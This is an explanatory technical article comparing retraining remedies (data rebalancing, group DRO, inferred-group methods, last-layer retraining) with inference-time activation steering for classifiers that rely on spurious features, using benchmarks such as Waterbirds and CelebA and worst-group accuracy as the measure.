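# Steering representations at inference time versus retraining, as remedies for reliance on spurious features

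## What is a spurious feature, and how is reliance on one measured?

Researchers use Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, to study a common fault in machine learning, in which a trained model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the dataset by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenes of oceans, lakes, and bamboo and broadleaf forests from another. In the training set, they placed 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A model can therefore do well on these pictures by recognizing either the bird or the background. Ordinary training tends to produce models that rely on both, and these models often misclassify waterbirds on land, such as a gull in a forest.

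The background in these pictures is a spurious feature: it predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. The bird's shape is a core feature because it does determine the label. Researchers call reliance on a spurious feature shortcut learning. It also happens in datasets that were not designed to produce it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens.

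Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of classifying the same bird photos by habitat, which would make the background the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in collecting the data. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so any large photo collection will contain that correlation, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of sampling. Models take such shortcuts because nothing in a set of images and labels rules them out, and because training tends to favour whichever feature is simpler or less noisy.

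Steering edits a model's activations (the vectors of numbers it computes for an input) while the model runs, without changing the trained weights. Retraining changes what the model has learned by training all or part of it differently. Comparing these remedies requires a measure of reliance, usually worst-group accuracy.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A group, written g = (y, a), is the set of examples that share a label y and a value a of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has two labels and two backgrounds, so it has four groups. Its training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The rare combinations, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, are the minority groups.

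Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the model f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is a penalty for a wrong or unsure answer. Every example counts the same, so a group of 56 contributes about 1.2% of the sum. Worst-group accuracy drops the averaging across groups. One computes the accuracy inside each group separately and keeps the lowest:

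worst-group accuracy = min over g of P(f(x) = y | g)

Because the groups differ so much in size, average accuracy can be high even when worst-group accuracy is zero. A classifier whose output depends only on the background correctly labels all 3,498 landbirds on land and all 1,057 waterbirds on water, which is 4,555 out of 4,795 images, or 95.0%, but it gets every image in the other two groups wrong. A model that misclassified only the waterbirds on land, but all of them, would average 98.8% and also have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

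Real networks can behave almost like the background-only classifier. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, with standard settings and got 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on the worst group. When they stopped after a single pass through the training data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, nearly what the background-only classifier would get. The two models differed by 3.5 points in average accuracy and by more than 53 in worst-group accuracy. The fully trained network also classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) informally describe this as memorising, meaning that a large network fits the rare images through patterns that do not carry over to new ones.

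The averages above weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues do. In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. A plain average over those images would therefore give the background-only classifier an accuracy of 50%.

### The four standard benchmarks

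Three other datasets recur alongside Waterbirds. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, MultiNLI of pairs of sentences and CivilComments of comments on online articles. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list the composition of all four training sets:

| Benchmark | Label | Group sizes by spurious attribute (share of training set) | |
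|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | on land: 3,498 (73.0%) | on water: 184 (3.8%) |
| | waterbird | on land: 56 (1.2%) | on water: 1,057 (22.0%) |
| CelebA | not blond | woman: 71,629 (44.0%) | man: 66,874 (41.1%) |
| | blond | woman: 22,880 (14.1%) | man: 1,387 (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation: 57,498 (27.9%) | negation: 11,158 (5.4%) |
| | entailment | no negation: 67,376 (32.7%) | negation: 1,521 (0.7%) |
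| | neutral | no negation: 66,630 (32.3%) | negation: 1,992 (1.0%) |
| CivilComments | not toxic | no identity: 148,186 (55.1%) | identity: 90,337 (33.6%) |
| | toxic | no identity: 12,731 (4.7%) | identity: 17,784 (6.6%) |

Some other papers attach the four numbers in the Waterbirds row to different groups. Kirichenko and colleagues, for instance, give 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water. The original description resolves the discrepancy, since it identifies the group of 56 as waterbirds on land, and 56 is 5% of the 1,113 waterbirds.

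In CelebA, the task is to classify whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender as the dataset records it. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. This shortcut is more lopsided than the one in Waterbirds, because being male is strong evidence against blond hair but being female is only weak evidence for it. In experiments by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, ERM reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

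In MultiNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". These words appear in 7% of the training pairs, and 76% of those pairs are contradictions because of how crowd workers wrote the sentences. A model trained with ERM has an average accuracy of 82.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 65.7%.

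In CivilComments, the task is to predict whether a comment is toxic, and the spurious attribute is whether it mentions a demographic identity such as a gender, religion or race. Of the comments that mention one, 16% are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. The table shows the coarser of two versions, which merges all identities into a single yes-or-no attribute. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes between training and test data, uses the other version, which keeps eight identities separate and takes the lowest true positive or true negative rate across them as the worst-group score. A comment can therefore belong to several groups at once, unlike in the definition above. On that version, ERM scored 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst group.

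### How far to trust the number

The ERM baseline varies considerably between papers. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, and in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* they got 85.5% on the worst group from plain ERM, compared with the 60.0% above. They tried 50 random combinations of training settings and kept the model that did best on the worst group of a validation set, which is labelled data held back for such choices. A remedy that reaches 85% would beat the lower baseline by 25 points without improving on the higher one, so gains are comparable only within a paper or between papers that tune their models equally thoroughly.

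Scores on small groups are also noisy. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men (*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, 2026), so a single photograph changes accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 3.7 points for one of their ERM scores on CelebA, so a difference of two or three points between remedies on that dataset may be noise.

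A model may score low on the worst group because the group is hard, rather than because the model relies on the spurious feature. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two causes. They trained one model with ERM and another with each group reweighted to count equally, then compared the probabilities the two models gave to the correct labels of the worst test group. Their measure, K, is the logarithm of the reweighted model's probability divided by the ERM model's, and it is high when the spurious correlation makes the task difficult. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 1.00 for CivilComments, but −0.15 for MultiNLI. A better worst-group score on MultiNLI is thus weak evidence that a model has stopped relying on negation words. Bell and colleagues also found that the best method on Waterbirds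 was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, so a ranking from one dataset may not hold on another.

Computing worst-group accuracy requires knowing which group each test example belongs to, so someone has to annotate the groups. Model selection needs these labels too. When Idrissi and colleagues removed the attribute labels from the validation set and picked models by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points depending on the method, averaged over the four benchmarks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that even methods that train without group labels use them to choose the final model. Automatic labelling is a poor substitute so far. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used a tool called SpRAy to infer the groups, and for some minority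 groups as few as 20% of its labels were correct.

More fundamentally, the measure covers only spurious features that somebody has already named. If a Waterbirds model also relied on the lighting, the four groups would not reveal it. Some tools search for such features without labels. One of them, *SPELUNKA* (2026), found "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" on Waterbirds. This is encouraging, but the spurious feature in Waterbirds was already known, and finding a feature in the images does not show that a model relies on it.

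*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped Waterbirds from its evaluation because the three pretrained image models it used, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to pick up the correlation between bird and background. This result probably depends on how one trains and tests the model, since other researchers have fine-tuned a ViT on Waterbirds and found that it relied on the background. One response is to make the test harsher, as *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) does by rebuilding Waterbirds with 2,066 training birds and no exceptions to the correlation, so that the background predicts the training labels as well as the bird does.

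### Where each remedy acts

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025), in *No Training Wheels*, describe the steps for a vision transformer (ViT), a common type of image network. The network cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. It adds one extra vector, the class token, which gathers information from the whole image. Each layer then updates all the vectors and passes them on. The vector that a layer computes is an activation, also called a representation or, near the output, an embedding. At the end, the final linear layer multiplies the class token's activation x by a matrix of learned weights W:

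scores = W x

The model gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. Networks such as ResNet-50 have different internals, but they also end in a linear layer.

With two classes, only the difference between the two scores matters, and that difference is w · x, where w is one row of W minus the other. Suppose now that the background shows up in x as movement along a single direction b, so that x = c + s b, with c carrying the information about the bird and s depending on the background. Then

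w · x = w · c + s (w · b)

and the last term is the model's reliance on the background. The picture is simplified, since a concept may occupy several directions and overlap with others. It is not far off for Waterbirds, however: Kirichenko and colleagues found that the scores for an image are roughly the scores for its background plus the scores for its bird.

The remedies act at different points along this path. Rebalancing changes the training data by dropping, repeating or reweighting examples so that groups or classes count equally, and training then proceeds as usual. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps the data but changes the loss, putting more weight on the groups where the loss is highest. Both methods normally alter weights throughout the network, so they can change x as well as w.

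Last-layer retraining takes a network already trained with ERM, freezes the layers that compute x, and fits a new W on held-out data, aiming to make w · b small. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is the variant in which the held-out data contain equal numbers of examples from each group. The approach depends on x encoding the core feature, which it often does even when the network relies on the background.

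Steering leaves W and all other weights as they are and edits the activations at inference time, that is, while the model is processing a new input. One can add or subtract a fixed vector, called a steering vector, or one can set the component along b to zero, which is directional ablation. For a direction b of length one the ablated activation is

x′ = x − b (b · x)

after which s no longer affects the score. Concept removal, or erasure, applies a fixed transformation designed to delete everything the activations reveal about the background, which may take more than one direction. Such edits can also come at earlier layers, in which case the later layers go on computing from the altered vectors. The two families overlap where researchers edit the activations and then train the final layer again, a step known as refitting.

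Four criteria matter in choosing among these remedies. The first is worst-group accuracy, with the reservations above. The second is how much computing time a method needs, for training and for each prediction, and which group labels it needs. The third is reversibility, or whether one can switch the remedy off and get the original model back. The fourth is how the model behaves when the data shift again. For example, Bell and colleagues built Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes in place of water and land. There is no obvious reason why an edit that removes the difference between a lake and a forest would help there.

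## How do data rebalancing and group-robust optimisation work?

In ordinary training on Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land hardly affect the loss. Rebalancing and group DRO both give such a group more weight. Rebalancing sets the weight before training based on group sizes, whereas group DRO adjusts it during training based on group losses.

### Dropping, repeating and reweighting examples

Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest one. Upsampling keeps all the data but draws examples from smaller groups more often, so that every group is drawn equally often. Upweighting leaves the sampling unchanged and multiplies each example's loss by 1/p_g, where p_g is its group's share of the training set. On Waterbirds the multiplier is about 86 for a waterbird on land and 1.4 for a landbird on land. Upsampling and upweighting are equivalent on average,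 since drawing an example twice as often has the same expected effect as doubling its loss.

All three also come in a class version, which equalises the labels instead of the groups and so requires no annotation of the spurious feature. The table works out the effect on Waterbirds, where one pass through the data (an epoch) means 4,795 draws:

| Group | Images | Left after group subsampling | Left after class subsampling (expected) | Draws per image per pass, group upsampling | Draws per image per pass, class upsampling |
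|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| landbird on land | 3,498 | 56 | 1,057 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| landbird on water | 184 | 56 | 56 | 6.5 | 0.65 |
| waterbird on land | 56 | 56 | 56 | 21.4 | 2.2 |
| waterbird on water | 1,057 | 56 | 1,057 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Group subsampling throws away 95% of the images. Group upsampling keeps them all but repeats each waterbird on land about 21 times per pass. Both methods make the background useless for predicting the label. Class balancing leaves the background predictive, because 95% of each kind of bird stays on its usual background. It can still improve accuracy on waterbirds on land by removing the general bias towards "landbird", the more common label.

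### How far simple balancing goes

Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods with group DRO and tuned each as thoroughly as their ERM baseline. All of them used group labels for tuning, and the last three in the table also used them in training.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class subsampling | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
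| Class upsampling | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group upsampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

*Worst-group accuracy, in per cent.*

Group subsampling came within 1.7 points of group DRO on average, and a pass took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO. The three methods that train with group labels differ significantly only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too drastic for this dataset. Few pairs contain negation words, so the correlation is mild, and removing it completely by subsampling discards most of the training data. Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI may also have little to do with shortcuts, because Bell and colleagues found that low scores on that benchmark mostly reflect hard examples.

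Group upsampling with early stopping resembles group subsampling, because both leave out part of the majority group. The best upsampling run on Waterbirds stopped after three passes. By then, training had used only about two thirds of the landbirds on land, while it had drawn each waterbird on land more than 60 times.

### When class balancing backfires

Idrissi and colleagues advised against class subsampling because it did badly in these experiments, scoring ten points below ERM on CivilComments. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that the choice is less simple. They fine-tuned larger pretrained models and, unlike Idrissi and colleagues, trained them without early stopping.

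Under those conditions, class upsampling and class upweighting failed on CelebA and CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy fell during training until it was no better than with no balancing. These two benchmarks have the most unequal classes, at 5.7 to 1 and 7.9 to 1. The likely cause is overfitting, because CelebA has only 1,387 blond men and each comes up almost six times as often as a person with other hair. Well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent the decline, which would explain why Idrissi and colleagues got good results from the same method.

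Class subsampling fails on Waterbirds for another reason, which the table of counts above shows. The larger class, landbirds, contains a small group, the 184 landbirds on water, and subsampling cuts it to about 56. In CelebA the only small group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class. Subsampling keeps all of them, and their share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. As a result, class subsampling lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and raised it on CelebA. Someone without group labels may not know which of these situations they are in.

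LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise, mixture balancing, which subsamples the larger class to a ratio such as 2 to 1 and then upsamples the smaller class to match. It was the best class-balancing method on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while plain subsampling remained best on CelebA (74.1%). Selecting the method with the highest worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, led to the same choice on all three datasets as selecting by worst-group accuracy. *Group Robustness under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025) reports the same failures and the same benefit from mixture balancing, but Zhang also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so this is not independent confirmation.

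### Group DRO as an algorithm

Group DRO looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the loss of the worst group:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here L_g is the average loss in group g. Switching abruptly to whichever group is currently worst makes training unstable, so Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues give each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to one, and shift them gradually. In its batch form, each step of training goes as follows:

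1. Compute the loss L_g of each group on the current batch.
2. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(η L_g), where η sets how fast the weights move, and divide all of them by their sum.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss: θ ← θ − ε Σ_g q_g ∇L_g(θ), where ε is the usual learning rate.

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights of 0.25 and η is 0.5. Their losses are 0.1 (landbirds on land), 0.9 (landbirds on water), 1.2 (waterbirds on land) and 0.2 (waterbirds on water). The multipliers are then exp(0.05) = 1.05, exp(0.45) = 1.57, exp(0.6) = 1.82 and exp(0.1) = 1.11. Dividing by their sum gives new weights of about 0.19, 0.28, 0.33 and 0.20. The next gradient step therefore counts waterbirds on land 1.7 times as heavily as landbirds on land, however many pictures each group has. If the losses never changed, waterbirds on land would hold 81% of the weight after ten updates.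 In practice, their loss falls as the model improves on them, and weight shifts to whichever group then has the highest loss.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues proved that for convex problems, in which the loss has a single valley, the group DRO algorithm converges to the lowest possible worst-case loss, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T after T steps. Some set of fixed group weights would reach the same solution for these problems. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and fixed weights may not reach group DRO's solution, whichever weights are chosen. In one constructed example with two data points, group DRO's solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

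The gap also showed up in experiments. With both methods tuned over the same range of penalties and stopping points, group DRO beat group upsampling by 91.4% to 88.0% on Waterbirds, 88.9% to 83.3% on CelebA and 77.7% to 64.8% on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues found a smaller lead over balancing, and none on Waterbirds, so the lead seems to depend on how well the baseline is tuned.

### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

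With standard settings, group DRO beat ERM by 17 points on the worst Waterbirds group, reaching 76.9%, but only matched it on CelebA. Both networks had fitted their training sets almost perfectly, memorising the rare images. When even the worst group's training loss is near zero, shifting weight between groups changes almost nothing.

The remedy is to stop the network from fitting all the training data, which forces a trade-off between groups. An L2 penalty does this by adding λ‖θ‖² to the loss, which keeps the weights small. When Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% and 86.7%. The same penalties lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy to 21.3% and 37.8%, because a model that cannot fit every group minimises the average loss by fitting the rarest one poorly. Early stopping also worked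 for group DRO, which reached 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, where stronger penalties had not helped.

Even then, small groups generalise worse. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss before comparing groups, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. At C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the smallest group (waterbirds on land) and 0.03 for the largest (landbirds on land). Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

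The simpler methods differ in how much they depend on strong regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, group DRO lost 10.3 points on average and group upsampling lost 12, but group subsampling lost only 1.5.

### Why larger models can make upweighting fail

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues studied the difference between upweighting and subsampling by varying model size. They trained a small image network on CelebA with upweighted groups and made its layers progressively wider. The narrowest version had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The widest versions fitted the training data perfectly and had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower.

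"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" explains large models' reliance on spurious features by how much they have to memorise. A large network can reach zero training error on Waterbirds by using the background and memorising the 240 exceptions, or by using the bird's shape and memorising the images in which the shape is hard to read. If the shape is hard to read in more than 5% of the 4,795 images, using the background requires less memorising. The paper proves that, in a simplified linear model, memorising more examples requires larger weights and training favours the solution with the smallest weights. The model therefore relies on the spurious feature when exceptions are few and the core feature is noisy.

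Upweighting does not change this calculation. When a linear model can separate the training data perfectly, unregularised training converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest examples on either side. Counting an example 86 times does not move that boundary, but deleting examples can. Group subsampling leaves 224 Waterbirds images, and the background suggests the wrong label in half of them, so a model that relied on it would have to memorise 112 images. On CelebA, a large network trained on the subsampled 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than that of the best small network trained with upweighting. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for widest-margin classifiers on heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are frequent.

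Larger models are not always worse. The result came from a small network and from linear models on top of fixed features, whereas most people now fine-tune large pretrained models. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models of 3.4 to 101 million parameters and found that, with the right form of class balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among those that fitted the training data perfectly. Without balancing, or with the wrong form, increasing model size made no difference to worst-group accuracy or lowered it.

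### Inferring the groups when labels are missing

Group balancing and group DRO require someone to annotate the spurious feature throughout the training set. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replaced these annotations with a model's mistakes. They trained a first model with ERM and stopped early, while it still relied on the shortcut. They then trained a second model from scratch on the training set, with each example the first model misclassified repeated λ times. This raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA.

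The mistakes are only a rough guide to the minority groups. On Waterbirds, they included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up just 19% of all the mistakes. The reported rates imply that about half were waterbirds on water, which follow the correlation and were misclassified only because waterbirds are the rarer class. Just Train Twice is therefore partly a form of class balancing. Removing the waterbirds on water from the mistakes lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. Replacing every misclassified image with a random one from the same group barely changed accuracy (86.0%), so the benefit comes from the mix of groups rather than the particular images. In their own runs, Idrissi and colleagues found that plain class upsampling did slightly better on average than Just Train Twice (76.2% against 74.1%).

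Group labels are also still needed for tuning. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below ERM on both. A small labelled set may be enough, since tuning with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images) gave 86.9%, but a twentieth gave only 76.0%.

*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) uses a first model's predictions as stand-ins for the spurious feature. It then trains a second model to produce similar embeddings for examples with the same label but different predictions, and dissimilar embeddings for examples with different labels but the same prediction. This method reached 88.8% on CelebA.

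A first model trained to predict the label will pick up some of the core feature too, which blurs the inferred groups. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, address this with GIC, short for group inference via data comparison. It requires a second dataset with a different mix of groups, which can be unlabelled. GIC trains a classifier whose output â should predict the label y in the training data, but should relate to y differently in the comparison data. With labelled comparison data, the quantity to minimise is

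H(y, â) − γ KL(P_train(y | â) ‖ P_comp(y | â))

H is the cross-entropy, which is low when â predicts the label well, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. If â tracks the background, the KL term is large, as intended. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, while in a dataset where birds appear equally often on both backgrounds, the figure is the overall share of waterbirds. If â tracks the bird's shape, its relation to the label is the same in both datasets and the KL term is zero. The label and â together define the inferred groups, which any method that takes group labels can use.

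With group DRO, groups from GIC gave 80.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 75.6% for groups from an ERM model. With subsampling, the figures were 83.5% and 79.4%. Mixup, which trains on blends of images that share a label but differ in â, gave the best results, with 86.3% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA. Some of GIC's errors may help Mixup. On CelebA, GIC tends to group short-haired women with the men, and blending in their pictures weakens the link between blond hair and a typically female appearance. The same errors harm subsampling because they fill the supposed minority group with majority examples.

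### Training on pairs

These methods can do little when the training set contains no exceptions to the spurious correlation, because there is no minority group to enlarge. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) supplies the missing information with pairs of images that differ only in the spurious feature, such as the same bird on two backgrounds. Each training step begins with a corrective update, which brings the two versions closer together in the features that feed the final scores while keeping different classes apart. An ordinary update on the training labels follows. If the model's predictions differ within too many pairs, the method shrinks the ordinary gradient to a fraction of the corrective one so that it cannot undo the correction.

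They tested this on Waterbirds-100, a version in which every training bird is on its usual background. With 124 pairs, worst-group accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 37.9% for ERM and 56.7% for the best rival, which steers the network's attention with language descriptions. Using the two losses without the rescaling gave 33.1%. On CelebA the method reached 74.7%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points over ten runs. The CelebA pairs came from an image generator instructed to change a person's gender, which often also changed the hair or added artefacts. The approach thus works best when the spurious feature can be edited cleanly, and it requires someone to have identified that feature. Group labels still seem to help more where they exist. Surner and colleagues list DKT, a 2025 method that uses them, at 92.3% on CelebA.

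The table sets the results beside the group labels behind them:

| Method and source of the figures | Group labels in training | Group labels in tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (Liu and colleagues) | yes | yes | 91.4 | 88.9 | 69.9 |
| Just Train Twice (Liu and colleagues) | no | yes | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| Correct-N-Contrast (Han and Zou) | no | yes | 88.5 | 88.8 | 68.9 |
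| GIC with Mixup (Han and Zou) | no | yes | 86.3 | 89.4 | 72.5 |
| Invariance Pair Guidance (Surner and colleagues) | no, but uses pairs | yes | not tested | 74.7 | not tested |
| Best class balancing (LaBonte and colleagues) | no | no | 81.1 | 74.1 | 77.6 |

*Worst-group accuracy, in per cent.*

Small differences between rows mean little, since the figures come from different papers. The CivilComments column also mixes two versions of the benchmark, as LaBonte and colleagues use the coarser one and Liu and colleagues use the finer one. The tuning column matters more when choosing a method. Of the methods in the table, only class balancing got its scores without group labels, and it trails the best methods by 10 to 15 points on the two image benchmarks.

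## Why can retraining only the last layer be enough, and when is it not?

Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks that rely on the background usually encode the bird almost as well as networks trained without any shortcut. The background-reliant networks made errors mainly because their final linear layer put too much weight on the background. If so, replacing that layer should be enough. Retraining the whole network, as rebalancing and group DRO usually do, would be necessary if the network had never learned what the birds look like.

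### What a shortcut-reliant network has learned

Kirichenko and colleagues removed the backgrounds from test images to find out what their networks had learned. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on images of birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. (Without backgrounds, the groups differ only in the type of bird, so the worst group is the type that the network classifies less accurately.) They then trained a network without any minority examples, which are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary images and 94% on grey ones.

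The result also held when Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird was the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds.

In the same experiment, the network trained only on grey backgrounds could not learn the shortcut, yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was just 75.2%. Unfamiliar backgrounds can apparently cause errors even in a network that has not learned to associate water with waterbirds, so a low worst-group score is not entirely due to the shortcut.

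All these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned about birds during that pretraining. The Dominoes experiments remove that possibility by training a small network, ResNet-20, from random weights. Each image has one picture above another. The top picture is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious feature. The bottom picture determines the label and is harder to classify: a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. Kirichenko and colleagues made the top picture match the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

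When the top digit and the bottom picture were 100% correlated in training, the network relied on the digit alone, and worst-group accuracy was zero. Blanking out the digit is not a clean test of what the network learned about the bottom picture, because an empty space looks more like a 1 than a 0. Kirichenko and colleagues instead fitted a new linear classifier to the activations entering the final layer, using data with four groups of equal size. At correlations of 95% and 99%, this classifier identified the bottom picture almost as accurately as a network trained only on the bottom pictures. At 100%, it still did well when the bottom pictures were digits or clothing, but it failed when they were cars and trucks.

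A further comparison weakens the result for clothing. Activations can carry some information about a picture even if the network never learned to recognise it. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained a network only on the top digits and fitted a new final layer for the bottom pictures. It reached 92.5% on the 7s and 9s, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles. The networks trained on perfectly correlated Dominoes images beat these scores only on the 7s and 9s, with about 99%, and did about as well on clothing. So when the correlation is perfect, only the results for the 7s and 9s are good evidence that the network learned the core feature.

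If an easy feature predicts every training label, a network can drive its loss close to zero without encoding the harder feature, but even a few exceptions change that. On handwritten digits with colour as the spurious feature, a small network given standard training (ERM) reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.5% when colour and label were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 95%, its accuracy fell to 40.8%, and retraining the final layer raised it to 91.6%. At 99.5% and 100%, the original network scored zero, and retraining the final layer raised its accuracy to 80.4% and 77.3%, respectively.

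### Deep feature reweighting, step by step

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this diagnostic into a remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train the network with ERM on the ordinary training set, without group labels, and then freeze every layer except the last.
2. Pass held-out images through the network, save the activation x that enters the final layer, and rescale each of its entries to have mean zero and standard deviation one.
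3. Draw a group-balanced subset by keeping all of the smallest group and an equal number of random examples from each other group. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so the subset has 532.
4. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to this subset.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random subsets and average the ten sets of weights.

Logistic regression is the standard linear classifier. With the two labels coded as y = 1 and y = −1, step 4 looks for the weights w and constant w₀ that minimise

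(1/m) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ (w · xᵢ + w₀))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where m is the number of examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the original training data, the background predicts the label, so a large w · b, where b is the background's direction in x, lowers the loss. In a group-balanced subset, the background says nothing about the label, and any weight on it only adds noise to the score. The L1 penalty helps because it sets the weights of unhelpful entries to exactly zero. This matters when a ResNet-50 activation has 2,048 entries and there are only 532 images to fit. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

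Averaging last layers fit on different balanced subsets uses data that any single subset leaves out. On CelebA, a single fit gave about 85%, and an average of three gave 88.6%. The final network is no larger than the original, because the average of several linear layers is also a linear layer.

The only setting to tune is λ. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer on half of the validation set, chose the λ with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on the whole set. The first three rows of the table compare the result with ERM and group DRO:

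| Method | Group labels used for fitting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Group DRO | training set | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| DFR | validation set | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| DFR, last layer fitted to reused training data | training set | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| DFR, minority examples kept back for the last layer | training set | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |

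*Worst-group accuracy, in per cent.*

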